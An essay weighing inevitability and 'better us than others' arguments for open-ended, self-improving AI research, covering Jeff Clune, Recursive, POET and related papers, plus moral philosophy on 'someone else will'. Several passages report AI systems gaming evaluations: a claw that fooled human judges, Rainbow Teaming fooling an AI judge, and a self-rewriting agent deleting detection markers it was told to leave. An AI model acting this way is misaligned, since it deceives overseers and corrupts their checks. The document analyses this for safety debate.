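# "Someone will build it anyway": inevitability and "better us than others" arguments for open-ended AI research

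## Open-ended AI and the argument that someone will build it anyway

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end goal. Biological evolution is open-ended, and human technology arguably is too. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes inside computers, have tried for decades to make open-ended software. Some machine-learning researchers now see open-endedness as a way to reach AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

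Several of the people working on open-ended AI think it is dangerous. One reason they give for continuing is that someone will build it anyway, so people who worry about safety should be among the first to do so. The fullest statements of this argument come from the computer scientist Jeff Clune and his co-founders at Recursive, a startup that wants AI to do the work of AI researchers. They don't speak for the whole field, but investors have put $650 million into Recursive at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

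### Evolution and a two-legged robot

Evolution produced brains without aiming to. As organisms survived, they became part of one another's environments. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the example of gazelles, which made it possible for cheetahs to exist, which in turn made it possible for the microbes inside cheetahs to exist. Each solution creates new problems, and after billions of years the process shows no sign of stopping.

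*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the vague phrase "new and interesting" with two conditions that an open-ended system must meet, novelty and learnability. Both concern an observer who watches the system's products arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting the product that arrives at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). This means that, given what the observer knows at any moment, there is always a product further ahead that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so that watching for longer improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because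 it holds no surprises once the viewer has learned what static looks like. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated random channels also fails, because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a small program that comes close to this. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors. POET invents two-dimensional obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged robots, each controlled by a small neural network, to cross them. A short list of numbers defines each course by setting the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground.

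POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network, then repeats the same steps. When a robot scores at least 200 on its course (230 counts as solving it), the program copies the course and randomly changes some of the numbers that define it. It tests a robot on each new course and discards those where the score is below 50 or above 300, because they are too hard or too easy. It favours the most unusual of the remaining courses. Each new course gets its own robot to train on it. Periodically, the program also tests robots on one another's courses, and if a robot from another course outscores the course's own robot, its network replaces the existing one.

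Swapping helped POET find solutions it would otherwise have missed. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, and without swapping it never stood up, even after 3,000 more rounds of training. But at round 400 the program had created a variant of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the robot kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. At round 1,175 the program moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching robot reached 309 with the same amount of computation. Few people would think to use stumps to teach a robot to walk on flat ground. When Wang and colleagues switched the swapping off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest class.

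Robots trained from scratch on three courses that POET had solved did badly, with best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 over five attempts at each. They lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of obstacles and stay there. A more conventional curriculum, which made the ground steadily harder until it approached the target course, often worked on the easier courses but failed on the harder ones.

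The comparison is slightly biased toward POET, because Wang and colleagues tested the other methods on courses that POET had already solved. They also acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. POET is also open-ended only for a while. It can only create terrains that a handful of numbers can describe, so it will never produce a door or a game of chess, however long it runs. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stall once its robots can cross all of those terrains.

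### From obstacle courses to general AI

Clune saw POET as a first step towards an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would itself learn how to produce general AI. Most AI research, on his account, instead follows a "manual" path. People discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (a better memory module, a better optimiser), and someone will eventually have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together.

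Clune's idea has three pillars, each of which automates something that people now mostly design. The first is the architecture, with a search algorithm working out how to wire the neural network. The second is the learning algorithm, which comes from an outer round of training over many tasks. This produces a network that learns new tasks well, much as evolution produced animals that learn within a lifetime. The third is the environment, with the system generating its own training tasks in a useful order, as POET does with obstacle courses. Clune thought the third pillar was the hardest and the least studied.

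Clune points to history as evidence that the AI-GA path could work. Computer-vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook them. Clune also points to evolution, an unintelligent algorithm that produced human minds. Evolution shows that this is possible, but not that anyone has enough computation to repeat it, and Clune concedes that nature's version took "unfathomable amounts of computation". In 2019 Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first.

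The two paths have since converged. Hughes and colleagues propose combining open-ended algorithms with foundation models, the large networks trained on internet-scale human data, because those models already capture roughly what people find interesting. Open-endedness and AI-GAs are still different things. An AI-GA whose only goal was to pass the Turing test would stop once it succeeded, while a program that kept producing new kinds of music forever would be open-ended without producing general AI.

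Recursive self-improvement is AI that designs and builds better versions of itself, which then do the same. POET's robots get better at walking, but they never rewrite POET, and its outer loop stays as its programmers left it, so POET is not recursively self-improving. An AI-GA becomes recursively self-improving when the AI it has produced works on the next round of architectures, learning rules and tasks. In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as synonyms. This is fair as a description of the goal but a little imprecise about the mechanism, because an AI-GA can produce AI that never works on the AI-GA itself.

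Partial self-improvement loops already exist. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (yohasebe, 2026). Anthropic added that AI still had the most difficulty with research taste and alignment (getting AI to pursue what people actually want). Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, calls self-improvement a spectrum rather than a switch that someone flips, because every round still needs computing power.

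### Why advocates call it riskier

Clune's 2019 paper describes AI-GA research as more dangerous than the manual path for three reasons. First, progress could jump suddenly. An AI-GA might run for years to little effect because it lacks one ingredient, and adding that ingredient could set off a runaway process with no increase in computation. Clune thought this unlikely any time soon and expected warning signs. Second, builders would have less control over the AI's values, because they set up conditions and wait to see what emerges. A simulated world built on ruthless competition might well breed deception and violence. Third, the result would probably be a very large black box, though Clune reasonably adds that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that losing more interpretability may not make much difference.

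Later work has developed the point about values the most. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents want. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and humans ended up with hunger and sexual desire. In a changed environment, those drives now coexist with obesity and birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues don't consider all such divergence bad, since they trace much of what people value to humanity's escape from evolution's incentives, but it does make the outcome hard to steer.

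According to Lichtenberg, Socher told a conference in December 2026 that Recursive has enough control because "we define the rewards, we define the environments". In the terms of Ecoffet and colleagues, this is control over what the algorithm rewards. They were worried about the separate question of what goals the agents develop.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Position* that safety research should come before deployment. A safety check covers only what a system has produced so far, and an open-ended system will by definition go on to produce things that are harder to predict, so it can pass today and fail later. Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a system stops being open-ended for people who can no longer follow what it produces, so making it understandable is part of making it work at all. This gives builders a motive to solve the problem, but it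 doesn't solve it.

### The careful-leader argument

Anyone who accepts these risks and builds anyway needs a reason. One candidate is the careful-leader argument that, since the technology is coming, safety-minded people should be among the first to build it. The full argument has five premises.

1. Someone will build it regardless. This is the inevitability premise: soon after the technology becomes possible somebody will make it, whatever any one group does.
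2. The outcome is better if careful people lead. Care must be able to change how such a system turns out, which it can't if nobody knows how to control one.
3. Joining gives careful people a real chance to lead, or at least to shape what other developers do.
4. Joining does not speed up or worsen the race enough to cancel the gain. A race here is a contest in which being first brings a large advantage, so each developer is tempted to trade safety for speed.
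5. The careful people will stay careful under pressure, including when investors want results and a rival is about to overtake them.

Premise 1 does not by itself imply any course of action. Someone could accept it and work on regulation or defences, or stay out of the field, and whether "someone else will" can excuse an act at all is a separate moral question. It is also easy to confuse the claim that others would carry on if Recursive closed tomorrow with the much stronger claim that governments and companies acting together could not stop or delay the technology. The weaker claim shows only that one group's abstention would not prevent the technology, so the group's effort might still be better spent on collective restraint. According to yohasebe, Anthropic, which is itself automating AI research, calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

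Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension with premise 3. The more rivals are ready to build open-ended AI, the more plausible premises 1 and 4 become, because one more entrant changes little. But then one more entrant probably does little to improve the outcome either, which weakens premise 3. An advocate has to show that a newcomer can steer the race without hastening it. This is possible, since a small group might find a safety method that everybody copies, but premise 1 alone doesn't establish it.

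### Three arguments that resemble it

Advocates of self-improving AI make other arguments that are easy to mistake for this one.

Clune had called the AI-GA path more dangerous, so he had to explain why anyone should publicise it. Part of his answer in 2019 was that society is better off knowing what may be coming and can begin to prepare. This argument defends writing the paper but leaves open who, if anyone, should build the system.

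"A pause would fail" is a claim about policy. Socher argues that slowing everyone equally keeps the current leader in front, and that other countries won't slow down until they are ahead. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that a given researcher should join the research, because joining might make matters worse or achieve nothing. A developer can also build AI and still support a pause. Anthropic says it would support a coordinated international one under certain conditions.

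The argument that the benefits outweigh the risks is the most important one to keep separate from the inevitability argument. Clune's essay gives it as a first reason, citing cures for disease and material abundance, and gives inevitability as a second. A person convinced by the first reason has grounds to build self-improving AI even if nobody else would, so refuting the careful-leader argument would not refute Clune's whole case. One way to tell which argument a person relies on is to ask what they would do if every rival quit.

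### The main objections

Critics of premise 1 can say that the prediction of inevitability is partly self-fulfilling, because researchers who believe it, repeat it and use it to recruit others help make it true. This objection finds some support in the 2019 paper, where Clune observed that very few scientists were pursuing AI-GAs and urged society to invest substantially more in them.

The objection to premise 4 is that each careful entrant gives the others a new reason to hurry. The objection to premise 5 is that people who make the argument seldom accept binding commitments, meaning public promises with a stated trigger, a required action and an outsider who can check or enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) raises both objections against Anthropic, which presents itself as responsible. Max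 Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses the company of driving the race while warning about it, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, dismisses Anthropic's safety commitments as worthless.

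## What advocates of open-ended AI have written, 2019 to 2026

Jeff Clune first used the inevitability premise to explain why he was publishing a paper. Seven years later, having just co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, he used it to explain why he works on that technology. By then he no longer qualified the premise with an "if", and he drew a much broader conclusion from it. Clune and his colleagues have also written several papers about the dangers of open-ended AI that don't use the argument.

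### Why Clune published in 2019

Clune describes AI-GA research as more dangerous than the manual path, then asks why he should write about it. He was telling people about what might be a faster route to general AI and encouraging more of them to take it.

His first answer is that technology does more good than harm, though he adds that this one "could prove an exception to the rule". His second is that society is better off forewarned. He then turns to inevitability. If AI-GAs are the fastest path to general AI, he finds it hard to imagine society not pursuing them, and he struggles to think of a powerful technology that humanity failed to invent soon after gaining the ability. He concludes that "if it is inevitable", people should know about the risks and start organising to reduce them.

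This argument depends on two conditions, and Clune was quite unsure about the first. Its conclusion is also mild, since a danger need not be inevitable to justify preparing for it. Clune himself points out a few paragraphs later that if an asteroid had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, it would be foolish not to discuss how to stop it.

The premise of inevitability makes publishing seem low-risk. A paper that warns people about a dangerous method also teaches them the method. If others are bound to find it anyway, the paper makes it available a little sooner at most. But if they might never have found it, or might have found it decades later, the paper could help bring about the thing it warns of. The case for disclosure therefore depends on inevitability more than its mild conclusion suggests.

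Some people Clune respected, whom he calls "very intelligent", thought he shouldn't publish. He says that he discussed the matter with them at length and that the decision wasn't easy. He doesn't name them or give their reasons, so readers can't judge how good their case was. He decided that publishing was a service to society and better than leaving the subject to a few experts.

Elsewhere in the paper, he mentions further ideas for getting a program to generate interesting training environments, but says he can't share them because his team is still investigating them. Researchers routinely hold back ideas for a while in this way.

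### Recruiting for an inevitable technology

In the 2019 paper, Clune also tries to recruit researchers. He presents the shortage of AI-GA researchers, compared with tens of thousands on the manual path, as an advantage for newcomers, who would face less risk of somebody else publishing first and have fewer papers to keep up with. He says they would also be "future-proofing" their research for when learned systems replace hand-designed ones. He argues that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs reaching general AI first would justify a matching share of resources.

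This is awkward. If society is bound to pursue a technology, why does it need persuading?

The best reply is that a field with few researchers now can still fill up quickly once the hardware arrives. Clune's claim about history concerns what happens soon after a technology becomes possible, and in 2019 AI-GAs needed more computation than anyone had. Clune also thought that small teams could start on AI-GAs immediately, whereas the manual path might eventually need something like the Apollo programme. If he was right, entering the field would be easy once computing got cheap enough.

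Later events fit this reply fairly well. By May 2026 Recursive was one of several new startups in the area, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The Tokyo company Sakana AI has set up a lab for recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic is automating its own research.

Not all of this is independent evidence, though. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists the projects that the company's new laboratory builds on, and Clune helped create two of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine and The AI Scientist. The laboratory is therefore not evidence of what would have happened if Clune had kept quiet. Anthropic is a better example because it sells AI for writing code, so it had a strong commercial reason to use that AI in its own research.

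Clune's request for investment needs a defence other than inevitability. If researchers will pursue open-ended AI anyway, extra money mainly makes them do it sooner. Clune seems to recognise this, because he says his request assumes that the benefits of possibly getting general AI faster outweigh the risks of getting it this way, and that he thinks they do. A reader could accept that inevitability supports publishing and still reject the call for investment, which depends on that judgement about benefits and risks.

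Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on its way to human intelligence, and Clune worries that an AI-GA might make simulated creatures suffer too. He asks whether society should ban the algorithms that cause such suffering and work on AI-GAs that don't. Such a ban only makes sense if society can reject one version of a technology while pursuing another. This narrows the inevitability premise but doesn't contradict it, since some AI-GA may be coming whatever anyone does, even if people can choose which kind.

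### Papers about danger that don't use the argument

A year later Clune co-wrote a paper on the risks with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, in which they don't discuss inevitability. The closest they come is to say that growing interest and computing power may speed up progress, which makes it more urgent to study safety. They suggest learning from computer security, where researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and from biodefence, where researchers have to decide which science is responsible to do at all. The biodefence example seems at odds with the idea that refusing to do the work is pointless.

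Hughes and colleagues, including Tim Rocktäschel, who later co-founded Recursive, were keen to build open-ended AI and thought that foundation models might be only a few steps from it. But they write in their safety section that a powerful system with unsolved safety problems is "not one we should be striving to build", which treats building it as a choice. They don't argue, there or in their conclusion, that someone else will build it regardless. They apply the word "inevitable" to safety failures, and write that if such failures are inevitable and unpredictable, open-ended systems will have to adapt as the failures arise.

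*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, comes closer to the argument. It describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The program keeps an archive of working versions, has one modify itself, tests the result on programming tasks, and repeats. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. When a fixed agent made all the modifications, progress tapered off early, so self-improvement contributed to the gain.

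In their safety discussion, the researchers say they want to raise awareness of self-improving AI, particularly as "these systems inevitably become more capable". This briefly restates the 2019 case for disclosure. They did the work because they believe its benefits outweigh its risks. They also say they are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but that scaled-up versions could be.

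The AI Scientist is a program that thinks up machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes the papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) concludes by presenting a "fully AI-driven scientific ecosystem", with AI reviewers and entire AI conferences, as something to hope for. A later paper on the program, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), describes a small case of restraint. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three papers written by the program to a conference workshop, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three got an average score of 6.33, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

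The team withdrew the paper. They had decided beforehand to withdraw every submission, whatever the reviewers thought, because they didn't want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for AI-written research. Other groups could have submitted AI-written papers of their own, but Clune and his co-authors evidently thought their restraint was still worth something. They gave up little, since they could still report the reviewers' scores. We can't safely infer from this how they would behave if they had a self-improving superintelligence and had to answer to investors.

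*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI found solutions its developers hadn't expected. Clune and Lehman are co-authors, and the paper came out three months after Recursive's launch. In one case, people watched a simulated claw on a screen and judged how well it handled an object. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to succeed. In another, an AI controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable with coils meant for another purpose. The reactor's engineers were impressed but asked the team never to do it again in case the machine broke.

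Dharna and colleagues write that the stakes "could not be higher" and call for independent oversight and a public say in which values AI follows. They warn of an "arms race" between alignment techniques and the AI systems that find ways around them. They never argue in their discussion of safety that someone else would build open-ended AI anyway.

They also discuss an idea that makes trouble for the inevitability premise. In the 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, another pioneer of open-endedness, argue that the steps leading to a very ambitious goal seldom look like progress towards it. Clune agreed in 2019, and gave the example of microwave ovens, which came out of radar research and not out of attempts to heat food faster. But if nobody can recognise the steps in advance, it's hard to be confident that a technology will arrive soon, or that a rival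 would have found the same step. The premise can survive this, because enough people searching for long enough may stumble on the answer eventually. It does make "soon" harder to defend, and it suggests that an unusually creative group is less replaceable than the premise implies. (This is an inference from the book's main idea, and not a position that Stanley takes in any of the works discussed here.)

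### Recursive's launch

Recursive announced its plans in May 2026, when it had fewer than 30 staff and offices in London and San Francisco, Tech.eu reported. Google's venture arm GV and the investment firm Greycroft led its $650 million funding round, and AMD Ventures and Nvidia also invested, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The company had not yet published any concrete technical results. Two months later it signed a $410 million deal with Amazon's cloud business. By then, according to Amazon, the company was saying that its automated research system could outperform years of human optimisation and that this advantage "will compound".

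Recursive doesn't mention inevitability in making the case for itself. Its home page starts from a trend that Clune had also pointed to in 2019, that automated methods replace hand-designed ones as computing power and data grow. It concludes that the "fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that recursively improves itself using open-ended algorithms. Rocktäschel's reasoning, as The Decoder describes it, draws on the novelist Stanisław Lem, who imagined an "information barrier" beyond which knowledge grows too quickly for people to absorb. Recursive wants to get through the barrier by automating the scientific method. This reason for wanting the technology would apply equally if Recursive had no rivals.

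Claims about the "fastest path" have become more confident over the years. In 2019 Clune thought that AI-GAs might be the fastest path. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues wrote that "in our view" the fastest path would combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms. In 2026 Recursive states without qualification what the fastest path will be. The change matters because Clune originally claimed that society would pursue AI-GAs if they were the fastest path, and the company now asserts that condition.

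Recursive also says it is time to "massively scale up" safe, self-improving AI. A year earlier, Clune and his co-authors had written that their self-rewriting agent could become unsafe when scaled up. The company answers that worry with a promise to prioritise safety, but the promise's value depends on what binds the company to it.

Recursive leaves inevitability out of its pitch, which is unsurprising for a startup. Investors and recruits want to hear that a team can do something others can't, and Recursive says it is building the best team in the world. Arguing inevitability would weaken that claim, because it implies that another team would soon have succeeded.

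### Clune's essay

The premise appears again in an essay that Clune had put on his website by 19 May 2026, within a week of the launch. He writes that many people ask why he works on self-improving AI given the risks, a question he calls especially relevant now that he has co-founded a company. He says he has lost sleep over it for years, and he tells readers who worry about AI safety, "I am one of you."

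Clune begins with the benefits, which he thinks outweigh the risks. He then writes, "I believe it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI," and concludes that the best thing he can do is work hard to make it as safe and beneficial as possible. He wants the brightest people working on it, especially those who care about safety.

Clune's "if it is inevitable" from 2019 had become "I believe it's inevitable" by 2026. The 2026 essay drops the appeal to history and gives no evidence for the premise. Clune used to conclude that society should prepare, and now concludes that he should take part. He also describes different critics. In 2019 they were people who thought that publishing the idea was a mistake. In 2026 he says he respects those who "don't want to work on it", which makes disagreement sound like a personal preference, and he doesn't reply to anyone who thinks that Recursive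 itself makes the world more dangerous.

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that Clune should build it, because there are other ways to help. He has already tried some of them. He has advised governments and safety organisations, and he co-wrote a paper in *Science* calling on humanity to prioritise AI safety. The essay mentions this work to show that he takes the risks seriously, but it doesn't explain why co-founding a company will do more good than continuing it. It also doesn't discuss whether a new competitor might make everyone else hurry.

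His third reason, that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer, helps to fill the gap. He and his colleagues have already built some algorithms that do this. One, Rainbow Teaming, searches for many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. It's plausible that people who build the most advanced systems are best placed to develop tools like this.

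The tools can go wrong in the same way as the systems they test. Dharna and colleagues recount how Rainbow Teaming, which was supposed to find prompts that broke through a model's safeguards, instead found prompts that fooled the AI judge. In a side experiment described in *Darwin Godel Machine*, the researchers asked the self-rewriting coding agent to stop its underlying language model from claiming to have used software tools that it hadn't used. One version got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims, although they had told it not to change them. The researchers caught this, and another version made some real progress, so the experiment doesn't refute Clune's third reason. But these are tools for testing and repairing AI, and someone could work on them without trying to build a self-improving superintelligence.

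Clune believes that the benefits outweigh the risks, so his own decision may not need the inevitability premise. The premise matters more for readers who aren't convinced about the benefits. They could still accept his choice on the grounds that the technology is coming and it's better to have someone like Clune involved. For them, the case for his choice depends entirely on the unstated steps behind "therefore".

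The essay contains no separate argument for starting a company. Clune gives reasons for working on the technology and then applies them to Recursive. He could argue that this research needs a great deal of computing power and that a company can raise the money for it. That would explain why he needed a company, but it wouldn't show that the company makes the outcome safer.

### Socher's case against a pause

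Clune says he takes the risks extremely seriously, but Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, dismissed the doomsday stories as "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" at a *Fortune* conference on 7 December 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Socher said that robots that build robots would still need supplies, and that people who invent these scenarios credit the attackers with plenty of imagination and the defenders with none.

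He accepts that AI can pursue a goal in absurd ways. An AI told to raise a customer-satisfaction score, he said, will build a million bots to phone the hotline and leave top ratings. If it is then told that the customers must be real, it will give each caller a $1,000 gift certificate. He also called AI's growing skill at hacking "a major issue". But he expects the market to deal with misaligned AI, because a company that has spent billions on a system that doesn't do what people want will turn it off. Lichtenberg points out that this assumes the company can turn it off. It also assumes the company will notice the problem, and the claw that fooled its human judges shows how it might not.

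Socher offered Flint, Recursive's new coding model, as reassurance. It is open-source, has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and can run on a laptop, Socher says. He hopes that this will dispel some fears "because people can see". But people can learn rather little from seeing what Flint does about the research system that Recursive is building, and the fears are mostly about what happens while a system like that improves itself.

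Socher objected that a pause would serve whoever is in front, and also said that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. Whether a pause does favour the leader is a question for models of races. But a young company that is trying to catch up also has self-interested reasons to dislike a pause.

Socher makes only part of the careful-leader argument. He thinks that others will carry on, and he criticises laboratories that let swarms of AI agents loose without watching them carefully, which implies that Recursive would do better. But he mostly leaves out the danger, and if the fears are overblown, it matters much less whether careful people get there first. Socher and Clune, both founders of Recursive, therefore defend the company from rather different premises, and an objection that troubles Clune might not trouble Socher.

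### How many people make the argument?

Of the ten sources from these years with enough material to compare, only one contains the full argument from "this is inevitable" to "so I should help build it".

| Source | Closest thing to the inevitability premise | What the writer or speaker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Clune, 2019 paper | Society will pursue AI-GAs if they are the fastest path | Publish, and prepare for the risks |
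| Ecoffet and colleagues | Progress may speed up | Study safety |
| Hughes and colleagues | None in the safety section or conclusion | Don't strive to build unsafe systems |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | Self-improving systems will "inevitably" become more capable | Raise awareness |
| Yamada and colleagues | AI research systems will probably improve quickly | Agree on standards before publishing |
| Recursive, home page | Automated methods replace hand-designed ones | Build self-improving AI |
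| Clune, 2026 essay | Humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI | Take part, and try to make it safe |
| Dharna and colleagues | AI will probably keep surprising people | Improve oversight |
| Sakana AI | Two countries are already "sprinting on raw scale" | Build a version that needs less computing power |
| Socher, in Lichtenberg | Other countries won't slow down | Don't pause |

Sakana AI makes a "better us than others" argument without appealing to inevitability. It says that almost all the leading work on recursive self-improvement happens inside the world's two largest computing clusters. Japan has less computing power, so a Japanese laboratory has to find efficient methods, which other countries could then afford to use. The company objects that the leaders might keep the technology to themselves. It promises safeguards but doesn't claim to be the safer builder.

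Clune wrote or co-wrote six of the ten sources and co-founded the company behind two more, so this count is closer to a study of one man and his collaborators than a survey of a field. Lehman co-wrote two of the sources that don't use the argument. Rocktäschel co-wrote one, and he didn't use the argument when he gave his reasons at the launch either. Stanley didn't write or co-write any of the ten.

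Researchers who leave the inevitability argument out of a paper may still accept it. They use the safety section of a technical paper to describe hazards and precautions, and seldom explain there why they chose their careers. Lehman or Rocktäschel might agree with all of Clune's essay. None of the ten sources contains an argument against the inevitability premise, and Hughes and colleagues come closest to resisting the conclusion, in their sentence about what not to build. Researchers may also tell colleagues things they would never put in a paper, as Clune's unnamed critics did in 2019.

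Clune published a cautious version of the inevitability premise seven years before Recursive, while working at Uber, so he didn't invent it to justify the company. The confident version appeared just as he needed to explain why he had co-founded it. He may have grown more confident because AI had improved enormously, which would be a good reason, or because the premise is easier to believe when a company depends on it. His writings don't show which, and Clune may not know either.

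## Philosophical analysis: does "someone else will" justify doing it?

If Clune is right that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, does that justify his helping? Moral philosophers have argued about this sort of excuse for fifty years, usually with weapons research as the example. Hardly anyone accepts it from a hired killer, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it.

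### George and the keener rival

The best-known example is George, a chemist whom Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research faster. He made the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

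A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce overall, would tell George to accept because his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and he objects to the assumption that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that assumption, it makes no moral difference in itself whether George or somebody else develops the weapons. George's opposition to them counts as one preference among everyone else's, and he has to take the job because his rival would do it more enthusiastically.

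Williams thinks some commitments are what a person's life is about. If people must drop such a commitment whenever other people's plans change which action has the best outcome, their actions no longer come from their own convictions. He calls this an attack on their integrity, but he doesn't think integrity always takes priority. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to release nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, but denies that Jim could work this out just by counting the dead.

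The integrity objection applies to some AI researchers much more than others. George thinks the research is wrong, whereas Clune thinks the benefits of self-improving AI outweigh its risks, so Clune isn't betraying a conviction by working on it. The objection applies more strongly to someone who believes nobody should build superintelligence but takes a job building it because others will.

George also differs from a careful leader in how he would do the job. He would be better than his rival because he is less zealous, so the laboratory would get less done. A company that wants to lead has to get a great deal done. Even if the utilitarian is right about George, the example supports reluctant employees who hold dangerous work back. Founders who want to be first would also have to show that careful people can move quickly and still make the result safer.

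### An excuse that covers too much

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) took up the case of the weapons scientist two years later. Glover first points out that somebody can always be found to work as a contract killer or to supervise a gas chamber, so if "someone else will" were a good enough excuse, hardly any job would be wrong to accept. Unlike Williams, Glover thinks consequences should decide the matter, so he has to use them to show what is wrong with the excuse.

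One fault is to treat a small effect as no effect. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so in the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry as before, yet no bandit has done any one villager noticeable harm. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, an act with an effect too small to notice still counts for its share of the harm.

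Glover's principle bears on the claim that one more careful company hardly worsens the race. If twenty companies each hurry the others by an undetectable amount, the race still gets faster, and each company is responsible for part of that. Glover doesn't apply the principle to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, where a surplus vote doesn't change the winner. The principle therefore applies better to how fast AI develops than to whether anyone builds it.

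The excuse also leaves out side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the rival, who doesn't choose work for its usefulness, might not have done much good elsewhere. A refusal on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among other scientists, which a rival's failure to get the job would not do. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Anyone who takes the job meaning to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of their life.

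Glover admits that these effects won't always be large enough. A scientist with little influence, a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work might be right to take the weapons job. This is roughly George's position. But Glover makes an exception for someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose choices attracted enough attention to make a difference.

### You and your replacement

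Philosophers who study careers have turned the excuse that "someone else will do it" into a way to calculate how much difference a person makes by taking a job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013), a graduate called Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine. MacAskill says that Sophie's real contribution is therefore one life a week, the difference between what she and her replacement would achieve.

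MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie takes a well-paid job as an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give most of her salary away. The company would otherwise have hired another engineer, so her taking the job doesn't increase carbon dioxide emissions, and her donations help people. MacAskill compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Having Schindler or George in the role is better partly because each does less of the harmful work than the person who would otherwise have it.

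MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to every job. He won't defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even to raise money for charity. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, but replies that many people have no deep commitment against the careers in question. He also worries that idealists in lucrative jobs will pick up their colleagues' values and keep the money. To prevent this, he suggests that they announce their intentions so publicly that backing out would be humiliating or, at the extreme, sign a legally binding deed to give. Someone who joins an AI company to make it more careful runs a similar risk, and MacAskill's advice suggests that good intentions need to be backed by some outside commitment.

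Real replacement involves more than swapping Sophie for one other person. If George takes the job, his rival looks for another post, possibly in another weapons laboratory, and displaces somebody there, who also starts looking. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect and argues that the whole chain matters.

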